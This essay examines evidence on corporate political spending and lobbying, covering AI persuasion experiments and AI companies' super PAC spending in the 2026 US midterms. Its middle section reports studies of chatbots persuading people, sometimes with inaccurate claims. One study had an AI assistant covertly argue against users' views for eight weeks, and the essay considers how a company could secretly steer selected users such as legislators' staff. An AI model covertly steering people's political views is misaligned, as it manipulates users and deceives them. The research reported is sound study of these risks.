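If political spending earned high returns, companies should spend much more on it. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in the 1970s, and Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder took it up in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Candidates, parties and groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, in a year when the federal government spent about $1.8 trillion. Companies also gave less than the law allowed, with only about 4% of contributions from political action committees at or near the legal limit.

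Ansolabehere and his colleagues also reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions change how members of Congress vote. In about three-quarters of the tests, the effect was either statistically insignificant or in the wrong direction. They concluded that most political giving resembles charity more than investment. Individuals supplied most of the money, and they gave because they cared about politics.

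The evidence from these studies counts against the idea that companies routinely buy votes with donations, but it is weaker against other kinds of influence. A recorded vote comes at the end of a long process, and a donor may have persuaded a committee to drop a clause months earlier. Companies also spend several times as much on lobbying as their political action committees (PACs) give to candidates. Unlimited donations to super PACs have been possible only since 2010, although total spending on US elections is still tiny compared with the federal budget.

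In 2020 Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared the share prices of companies that had donated to candidates who narrowly won seats in Congress with those of companies whose candidates narrowly lost. Luck decides many close elections, so the two groups of companies should otherwise be alike. The researchers found no sign that backing a winner raised a company's share price. But the legal limits on such donations are low, and one member of Congress can rarely do much for a large company alone.

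Brazil used to allow much larger gifts, with companies able to donate up to 2% of their gross revenue until its Supreme Court banned corporate donations in 2015. Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Neal Richardson studied close races for Brazil's lower house in *The Spoils of Victory* (2014). When a candidate of the ruling Workers' Party narrowly won, public-works companies that had donated to the campaign received extra government contracts worth at least 14 times their donations. The effect was specific to that party and that kind of company. The companies also gained less than the face value of the contracts, since they had to pay for the work. Even so, this is much stronger evidence of a favour than a correlation between donations and votes.

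### What a dollar of lobbying earns

The most quoted figure for the return on lobbying is about $220 for every dollar spent. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated it in 2009 from the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which let multinational companies bring foreign profits home for one year at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Using lobbying reports and company accounts, they found that the 93 companies in their calculation spent about $283 million on lobbying and saved about $62.5 billion in tax.

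This is the average return on a successful campaign, and the sample excludes companies that lobbied for tax breaks that failed to pass. The calculation also assumes that companies would otherwise have paid 35% tax on their foreign profits, when many would have left the money abroad and paid nothing for years. More than 800 companies used the tax break, including many that had not lobbied for it, so a company could have received the same benefit without spending anything on the campaign.

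The average return is also a poor guide to what another dollar would earn. Let *V* be the value of a tax break to a company and *P(x)* the chance that it passes if the company spends *x* on lobbying. The average return is *V · P(x) / x*, but the return on the next dollar is *V · P′(x)*, where *P′(x)* is the increase in the chance of passing that the extra dollar brings. Suppose a company has spent $1 million on a tax break worth $220 million that is now almost certain to pass. If another $100,000 would raise the chance by 0.01 percentage points, the expected gain would be $22,000, so the company should stop there even though its average return is about 220 to one. This helps explain Tullock's puzzle, since companies may spend little on lobbying even when the average return is huge.

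Karam Kang made a more direct estimate of the effect of spending. Her 2016 study covered all federal energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008, including bills that failed, and modelled how companies on both sides decide how much to spend. Lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy passed, but the policies were worth so much that the average return was still more than 130%. That figure depends on her model of how companies behave, but it is far more believable than 22,000%.

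### Connections and risky lending

Companies that hire lobbyists are paying partly for access to particular people. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for members of Congress. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24% of their revenue. The drop was immediate and lasted for years, and it was larger when the senator had held powerful committee posts. A senator's departure does not change what a lobbyist knows about taxes or defence, so the lost revenue must mostly reflect the lost connection.

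Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found a similar pattern in 2014. When politicians moved to a committee with a different subject, lobbyists with ties to them tended to start working on that subject too. Both studies show that clients pay for lobbyists' connections to politicians, but they don't show how those connections help the client. A connected lobbyist might change a senator's mind, or might only tell the client early that a bill is going to fail.

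In *A Fistful of Dollars* (2012), Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel matched US mortgage lenders' lobbying reports to the loans they made in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes and expanded their lending faster. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on payments in the areas where these lenders had grown fastest. These lenders' shares fell unusually far when Lehman Brothers collapsed and rose unusually far when the government announced the bailout.

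Lobbying may not have caused the risky lending. Reckless lenders have more reason to fight regulation, so recklessness could explain both the lobbying and the lending. Either way, the study is worrying for safety regulation, because the companies that resisted regulation were the ones that most needed it.

### Mergers and *Citizens United*

Zingales's loop between market power and political power implies that companies will become more politically active as they grow. Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti tested one part of it in *Political Power and Market Power*, using data on US mergers, lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. Lobbying increased after mergers, even though merging companies could have saved money by dismissing one set of lobbyists. The evidence that campaign contributions increased was weaker.

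The result fits Olson's argument that a larger company keeps more of the benefit from a rule that helps its whole industry. The result does not show that the extra lobbying worked. Companies that merge may have been planning to expand into politics anyway, though the researchers tried to account for this.

The *Citizens United* decision offers a better test of the effects of political money because companies did not choose its timing. About half of the states had banned corporate spending on state elections, and the Supreme Court made those bans unenforceable in 2010. Researchers could then compare these states with the states that had already allowed such spending.

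Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams reported in 2016 that the Citizens United decision raised Republican candidates' chances of winning state lower-house seats by about four percentage points. In 2021 Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines found that states which lost their bans on corporate election spending then adopted more corporate-friendly policies. They found no such shift on issues that hardly affected companies, which makes a general swing to the right a less likely explanation. But in 2023 Cailin Slattery, Alisa Tazhitdinova and Sarah Robinson found no detectable effect on state tax rates, tax breaks for individual companies or tax revenue, even ten years after the decision.

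The conflict may come from the choice of policies to study. Companies compete for special treatment more than they disagree about taxes, and states were already offering generous tax breaks before 2010. Timing is a problem for all three studies because *Citizens United* came ten months before a Republican landslide. If states with bans were more likely to swing Republican for other reasons, the comparison would overstate the decision's effect. Corporate spending probably affected some state elections and policies, by amounts that are hard to estimate.

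### Narrow rules that few people follow

The link between a company's lobbying and a change in the law is clearest when the change is small. Congress often suspends the tariff on a single imported chemical or component at the request of a company that uses it. Rodney Ludema, Anna Maria Mayda and Prachi Mishra studied these requests from 1999 to 2006. A suspension was more likely when the company requesting it spent more on lobbying and less likely when its opponents spent more. An objection from a competing US producer also reduced the chance significantly, even if that producer spent nothing on lobbying. Congress used companies as a source of information, and nobody else was likely to comment on the tariff on one chemical.

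Agencies that write detailed regulations also depend on outside comments, and companies can influence who sends them. Bertrand, Bombardini, Raymond Fisman, Brad Hackinen and Trebbi examined federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016 in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021). After a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' did. When such nonprofits commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's own comments. Officials might not have known about the grants, and so might have thought that independent groups agreed with the company. The companies may have funded groups that already agreed with them, but even then the money helped to make their view look more widely shared.

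Political scientists writing for Good Authority, a website about political research, stress that business can lose because of skilled opponents, bad publicity or the difficulty of changing existing policy. It does best when nobody opposes it, which is often the case with narrow provisions because they cost each taxpayer very little.

Another reason researchers find influence over narrow provisions is that it is easier to detect. They can match one company's request to one line of law, whereas a broad reform has hundreds of possible causes. Companies could therefore have more influence over broad reforms than the studies can detect. Even so, the evidence suggests that companies would influence an AI law most in its technical details, such as an agency's rules for counting training compute.

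## Experiments on access and persuasion

Studies of donations have the same weakness as studies of lobbying, because interest groups choose which politicians to support. Politicians like to meet groups they agree with, so donors would get more meetings even if their money had no effect. A legislator may also court a donor who has so far given only to other politicians, so comparing recipients with non-recipients can miss an effect on both. Experiments avoid these problems by randomly choosing which officials hear from a donor, or which voters hear an argument.

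### Donors and meetings

For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, the political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran such a test in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. The group emailed the offices of 191 US representatives, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored the bill. It asked each office to meet about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The email called these people "local campaign donors" when it went to 64 randomly chosen offices and "local constituents" when it went to the other 127.

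A member of Congress or a chief of staff agreed to meet the group in 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations and 2.4% of those that did not. The figures rise to 18.8% and 5.5% if legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff are included. Offices that knew about the donations were not significantly more likely to grant a meeting of any kind (48% against 43%), but their meetings were with more senior people. The 12.5% and 2.4% represent only eight offices and three offices, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger than fivefold. But if the word "donors" made no difference, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

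The experiment is weak evidence about votes. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, at equal rates in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. A meeting lets a group make its case and takes time that the official could have given to others, but the official can listen and do nothing. Offices may also have assumed that donors knew or cared more about the bill. On the other hand, the email did not claim that anyone had donated to the legislator, and a lobbyist whose client has donated probably gets at least as much attention. Nobody offered a bargain, so this favouritism falls outside the quid pro quo corruption that the Supreme Court allows Congress to target.

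Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran a field experiment using freedom-of-information requests to city governments in five states. Their paper, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no evidence that donors had better access. But officials have a legal duty to answer a records request, whereas a meeting with a senior official is a favour, so this result and the earlier one could both be right.

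### Campaigns and voters

Election spending seems to win few votes directly. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field studies of mail, phone calls, visits and advertising with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The most optimistic figure the earlier studies could support was one in 175. Kalla and Broockman argue that this is because most voters follow their party and have by then heard all the arguments they are willing to remember.

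Campaigns did better in other circumstances. Mailers in state legislative races raised support by about three percentage points when they arrived months before the election, but the gain had disappeared by a later survey. The same mailers had no clear effect when they arrived close to election day. On ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels, contact moved votes by 3.2 points on average. The estimate for primaries was 4.5 points, though the margin of error included zero. Careful targeting also seemed to help. The canvassing group Working America ran early experiments to find persuadable voters, and in one state this approach gained 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017).

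A company that wants to remove a hostile legislator would therefore probably do better in a primary than in a general election. The threat of such spending might also influence legislators without changing how anyone votes in an election. These experiments provide less evidence about television and online advertising than about mail and canvassing, and they do not measure the value of getting existing supporters to vote.

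### Letters from a language model

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest. Blackwood (2023) reported for Cornell University that legislators answered 17.3% of the emails written by people and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3. On three of the six issues the reply rates did not differ, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

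The experiment used GPT-3, which was far weaker than the models of 2026. Even then, a penalty of two points mattered little to anyone who could produce thousands of letters at almost no cost. The signatures exposed the electricity companies' fake telegrams in 1935, but a language model can give every letter its own wording and story. However, a reply shows only that an office thought a letter worth answering. Legislators who learn how cheap letters have become may also start ignoring the real ones.

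### How persuasive a chatbot can be

Conversations with AI can change opinions much more than most campaign contact does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. The models argued for assigned positions in chats that averaged nine minutes, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Compared with that group, the most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved agreement by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. A month after one set of chats, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained.

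Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times as much training compute added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves, were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while giving it personal information about the user added less than half a point. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

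Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but the settings that produced the most claims also tended to produce more false ones. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, with 29.7% of its claims inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be more a by-product than a cause of persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

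Newer models also persuade better than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Its advantage seems to come from writing more. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Models held to human length and speed only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

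Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Their feeling that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate. But most of the persuasion had worn off by a follow-up survey five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which a short chat with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI company might therefore find it easier to turn sympathetic users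 into active supporters than to convert its critics.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In most of these trials, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what might happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to promote a policy. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 US voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, some of the other users had one openly persuasive chat about the same policy.

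Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by an AI assistant moved users' opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations. That would shift a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect could easily be zero. A single open chat moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points in the same vote. In the hidden persuasion experiment, the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten users never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give the assistant openings. Users whose habits gave the assistant more chances to argue were no more persuaded than the rest. Users in the hidden persuasion group also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

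This is the closest test so far of an AI company steering its own users, and the result is fairly reassuring. The researchers chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade, give it slanted sources, or keep steering users for years. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect hidden persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions. Detection would be harder if the company steered only a few selected users, such as legislators' staff.

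### Who gains from cheap persuasion

If AI makes persuasion cheap for everyone, a small charity could argue its case as well as a large company. The small open model that caught up with GPT-4o supports this hope, as does an experiment on public comments, which US agencies invite before they finalize a rule. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) gave some people a language model to help them write a mock comment on a proposed policy. Reviewers rated the assisted comments higher at every level of education, although the writers did not feel they understood the policy any better. Such help could matter most for technical rules, where companies often face little opposition.

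But equal access may not bring equal benefits. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave half of 645 Texas households a chatbot to help them appeal their property tax. The share that filed an appeal without hiring an agent rose from 41.4% to 50.5%, but the increase seemed smaller among less advantaged households. Organisations with their own lawyers and data may likewise get more from the same model than volunteers.

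Lower costs would not solve Olson's problem of collective action either. If AI cut the cost of the public's counter-campaign in the earlier example from $10 million to $100,000, each person's share would fall to a tenth of a cent, still far more than they could expect to gain by paying it. The lower cost would mainly help groups that already care about the issue and could raise $100,000 but not $10 million.

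The better argument that AI will concentrate influence is that the companies running popular chatbots already have an audience. When anyone can produce a persuasive conversation, the hard part is finding someone willing to have it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if two rival campaigns use the same model, its supplier can favor one by deciding which positions the model will argue for. The choice of supplier may also matter. Velez and colleagues report that *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

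For now, users' lack of interest in politics limits this advantage. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. So far, AI has made it easy for almost everyone to produce arguments but not to get attention, which favours whoever already has an audience.

### Untested routes to influence

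None of these experiments showed AI changing a law. No published trial appears to have given randomly chosen lawmakers or their aides a slanted AI adviser, though persuading one committee chair could matter more than persuading thousands of voters. No trial appears to have had rival AIs try to persuade the same voters throughout an election campaign, either. The studies of ordinary campaigns suggest that much of the persuasive effect might disappear once voters had heard both sides.

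The effects of a company using its own models to change policy at scale would be even harder to test. An experiment needs a comparison group that the treatment does not reach, but a company could change its model for every user at once. It could also persuade the public, advise officials and help friendly groups write comments at the same time, and the combined effect might be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The company could measure some of these effects by giving different users different versions of its model, and could keep the results to itself.

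## AI companies' political spending and its results

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI companies' executives and investors spent heavily to influence which lawmakers would regulate them. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that these PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, a figure from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of the candidates they supported in close races lost, but that is weaker evidence against the power of money than it appears.

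### Two networks

Leading the Future, a political network launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The network supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors.

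In April 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Federal filings showed only $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent in 50 races as of early December, according to White's tracker page, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The announced figure may have included pledges and money for the nonprofit. The Brockmans had pledged $50 million, but Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, relayed a report that Greg Brockman would not give the rest after a public backlash. Leading the Future reported no new donations from July to September, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

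Public First, its Anthropic-backed rival, wants stronger safeguards. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that these super PACs had spent $23.3 million in 14 races by 22 October 2026, but it lists only $12.9 million raised. Money from the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, probably accounts for most of the gap. The nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to the Democratic arm between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

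Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. The condition has limited effect because, if Anthropic's gift pays for research and publicity, the group has more of its other money left for campaigns. The group does not disclose where most of that other money comes from.

The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. According to a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both support some guardrails, such as protections for children online, and differ mainly over preemption.

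Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published on 29 September, used a wider count and found that AI developers and leading individuals had given a larger total, more than $180 million, to industry-affiliated super PACs and groups that hide their donors. That total includes gifts on both sides of the argument and money the groups had not yet spent.

### The crypto industry's model

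Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that cryptocurrency companies built for the 2024 elections. Josh Vlasto, a longtime adviser to Fairshake, also heads Leading the Future, according to White. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the groups' method as collecting a very large fund, attacking candidates who favour strict rules, and rewarding friends in both parties.

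The advertisements do not have to mention the industry. Before the Texas primaries in March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that praised Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement made no explicit reference to AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). Gober won the nomination. He presumably knows who paid for the advertisement, but his victory is not evidence that voters in the district wanted light regulation of AI.

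Fairshake says it backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it entered in 2026, or about 92%. White (2026) used a slightly different count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* and found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. A donor who backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin in the other 18 races would expect to win 83, one fewer than Fairshake's 84.

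The win rate also counts a $50,000 gift to a safe incumbent the same as the most expensive race in the country. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million in spending went to losing campaigns. The largest loss was in Ohio, where the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Brown won in 2026, after a 2024 defeat for which Fairshake had claimed credit.

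The crypto industry's spending was more successful in primaries. Of the $48.5 million that its super PACs spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million went to winners. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns persuade more people when voters cannot rely on party labels, although some of the winners would have won without help.

### New York's 12th District

The two AI networks fought each other hardest in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. By the tracker's count, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. Other estimates of the spending for him are higher. Sataua gives about $15 million for Public First, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million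 for all the super PACs that favoured AI safety. All outside groups together spent more than $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the year.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law, according to a news report republished by the advocacy group Encode, and pledged to pursue the same AI agenda in Congress. On election night he told the two companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." At most, Leading the Future replaced one supporter of AI regulation with another. Public First spent more than half its campaign money on a candidate who lost.

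It is hard to know how many votes either side moved. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. The two sides' spending may also have cancelled out. An anonymous source quoted in the report that Encode republished says Leading the Future is unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale, which suggests its strategists don't think the campaign worked.

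### The general election

After New York, the two networks mostly stayed out of close contests. By late October, according to Sledge, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, while $50.7 million had gone to primaries. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash but had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. Two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent about $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, criticized her for this support, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

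Anger over data centres may have cost Graham votes, but Republicans also lost Senate seats to Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. Leading the Future's $4.8 million was unlikely to prevent her defeat. If two million people voted, the margin was about 88,000 votes, so the group would have had to change the minds of about 44,000 people. At Kalla and Broockman's estimate of one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, that would take 35 million contacts, several times the population of the state. Television may be more persuasive than the mail and canvassing on which that estimate is based, but probably not by enough to have changed the result.

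In other races, party explains the results better than AI money does. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, won after Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on him and Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer. In Montana's 1st District, Leading the Future spent about $590,000 on a Republican who conceded to the Democrat. In Colorado's 8th District, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent, who lost.

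*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported the day after the vote that candidates backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But about $64 million of the money spent on the losing side was crypto money in the Ohio Senate race. The AI results come from only a handful of contests in a single unusual year.

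### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results went against the projects, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than half of the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that some Ohio towns, including Granville and Urbana, banned data centres outright, while others, such as Defiance, banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois votes were advisory.

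A result this lopsided is unlikely to be a side effect of a good year for Democrats. But the towns that voted were not a random sample, since people tend to organise such votes where a project has already angered them. A Bowling Green State University poll, which gives a better idea of opinion across Ohio, found that 71% favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

The voters were mostly worried about electricity, water, noise and land. A town that bans a data centre for those reasons has not taken a position on how a company should test its models, and the company can build elsewhere. The votes still matter for structural power, because a company's threat to move its investment works only if people want the investment. In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026),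 in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium on building them. Ten years ago, few candidates would have run statewide in Texas on a promise to turn such projects away.

### Persuasion, deterrence and access

Many people concluded that AI money stopped working once voters cared about AI, as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Candidates such as Andrews treated an opponent's AI donors as an advantage for their own campaigns. This explanation fits the facts, but so does a simpler one, that Republicans did very badly that year and the industry had backed several of them.

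Election results may also be the wrong way to measure the spending's effect. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the super PACs were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future's message was that anyone who pushed AI rules without consulting the industry would become a target. If a legislator quietly drops a bill in response, that effect doesn't appear in election results.

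An attack on one candidate could be worth the money to AI companies if it deters other legislators, even when it changes no votes. Suppose an $8 million campaign against one candidate makes each of 200 other legislators five percentage points less likely to sponsor a strict AI bill. The industry would then face ten fewer sponsors on average, at a cost of $800,000 each. The five-point figure is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one.

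Crypto is the best evidence for this view. In July 2025, the year after Fairshake's first big campaign, Congress passed a law the industry badly wanted on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar). Eighteen Democratic senators voted for it, and fear of Fairshake may have influenced some of them. But President Trump also wanted the law, and some Democrats thought weak rules were better than none. Fairshake should also be less frightening now that Brown has beaten it.

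Gifts to politicians in safe seats make more sense as a way to get access than as an attempt to win elections. In the experiment by Kalla and Broockman, congressional offices gave people more meetings with senior officials when they knew those people were donors. It is not publicly known whether AI donors have received such meetings or what came of them.

Money spent supporting politicians who back AI regulation should weaken the deterrent effect of spending against them. In the New York race, the legislator who wrote an AI safety law drew $8 million in attacks and at least $13 million in support. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, to drop his AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PAC money instead and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

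Anthropic competes with OpenAI, much as MCI did with AT&T, and Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting regulation that would help its business. Supporters of regulation also rely heavily on money from Anthropic and its staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and several employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars each. If Anthropic came to see strict rules as a threat, much of that money could disappear.

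### Lobbying

The amounts that AI companies report spending on federal lobbying are small compared with the campaign money. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. That was 61% more than a year earlier, but slightly less than Anthropic's average hourly revenue that quarter.

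Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in those three months (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, while Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million (digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*). The newer companies are catching up quickly, with Anthropic's spending almost tripling in a year and OpenAI's almost doubling.

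In October 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the EU's lobbying register to estimate that the digital industry spent €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million two years before. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. These figures cover lobbying on all subjects, from data protection to taxes, so the amount spent on AI lobbying is unknown.

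Registered lobbying spending does not include research grants, conferences or most public relations, and US law generally requires a person to register only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials regard as the problem. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned the funding of academics, and nine mentioned control over information. The experts worried most that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews provide a list of methods to look for, but 17 people's impressions cannot show how well any method works, and the study predates both super PAC networks.

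In a few cases, a company's request can be linked to a change in a legal text. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. *Time* magazine obtained the paper and reported in 2023 that the draft of the EU's AI Act then before Parliament no longer contained wording that would have treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had asked for similar changes, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the result.

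In July 2024, Anthropic published a letter asking for changes to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The next month Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted several of them. The new version no longer created a state agency for frontier models, and it limited the attorney general's power to sue a company before any harm had occurred. The governor vetoed the amended bill.

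Under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the changes to SB 1047 are a disputed case. Anthropic clearly sought the changes and probably caused some of them. Whether they moved the bill away from the public interest is disputed because Anthropic argued that the original would have imposed rigid rules before anyone knew which precautions worked. Anthropic also made its request in public, which is unusual. Companies make most requests to lawmakers in private meetings, and researchers have little chance of tracing those to a particular clause.

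### What the public wants

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Public First's spending shows that this is an exaggeration, but the public does want more regulation than the largest donors do. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of US adults said that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Americans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

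Answers to questions like these depend on the wording. Few people oppose "safety" in the abstract, and someone who supports rules in general may have no opinion on licensing, liability or preemption, which lawmakers have to decide. The surveys are good evidence that a politician could support stricter rules without offending most voters, but they reveal little about which rules voters would choose.

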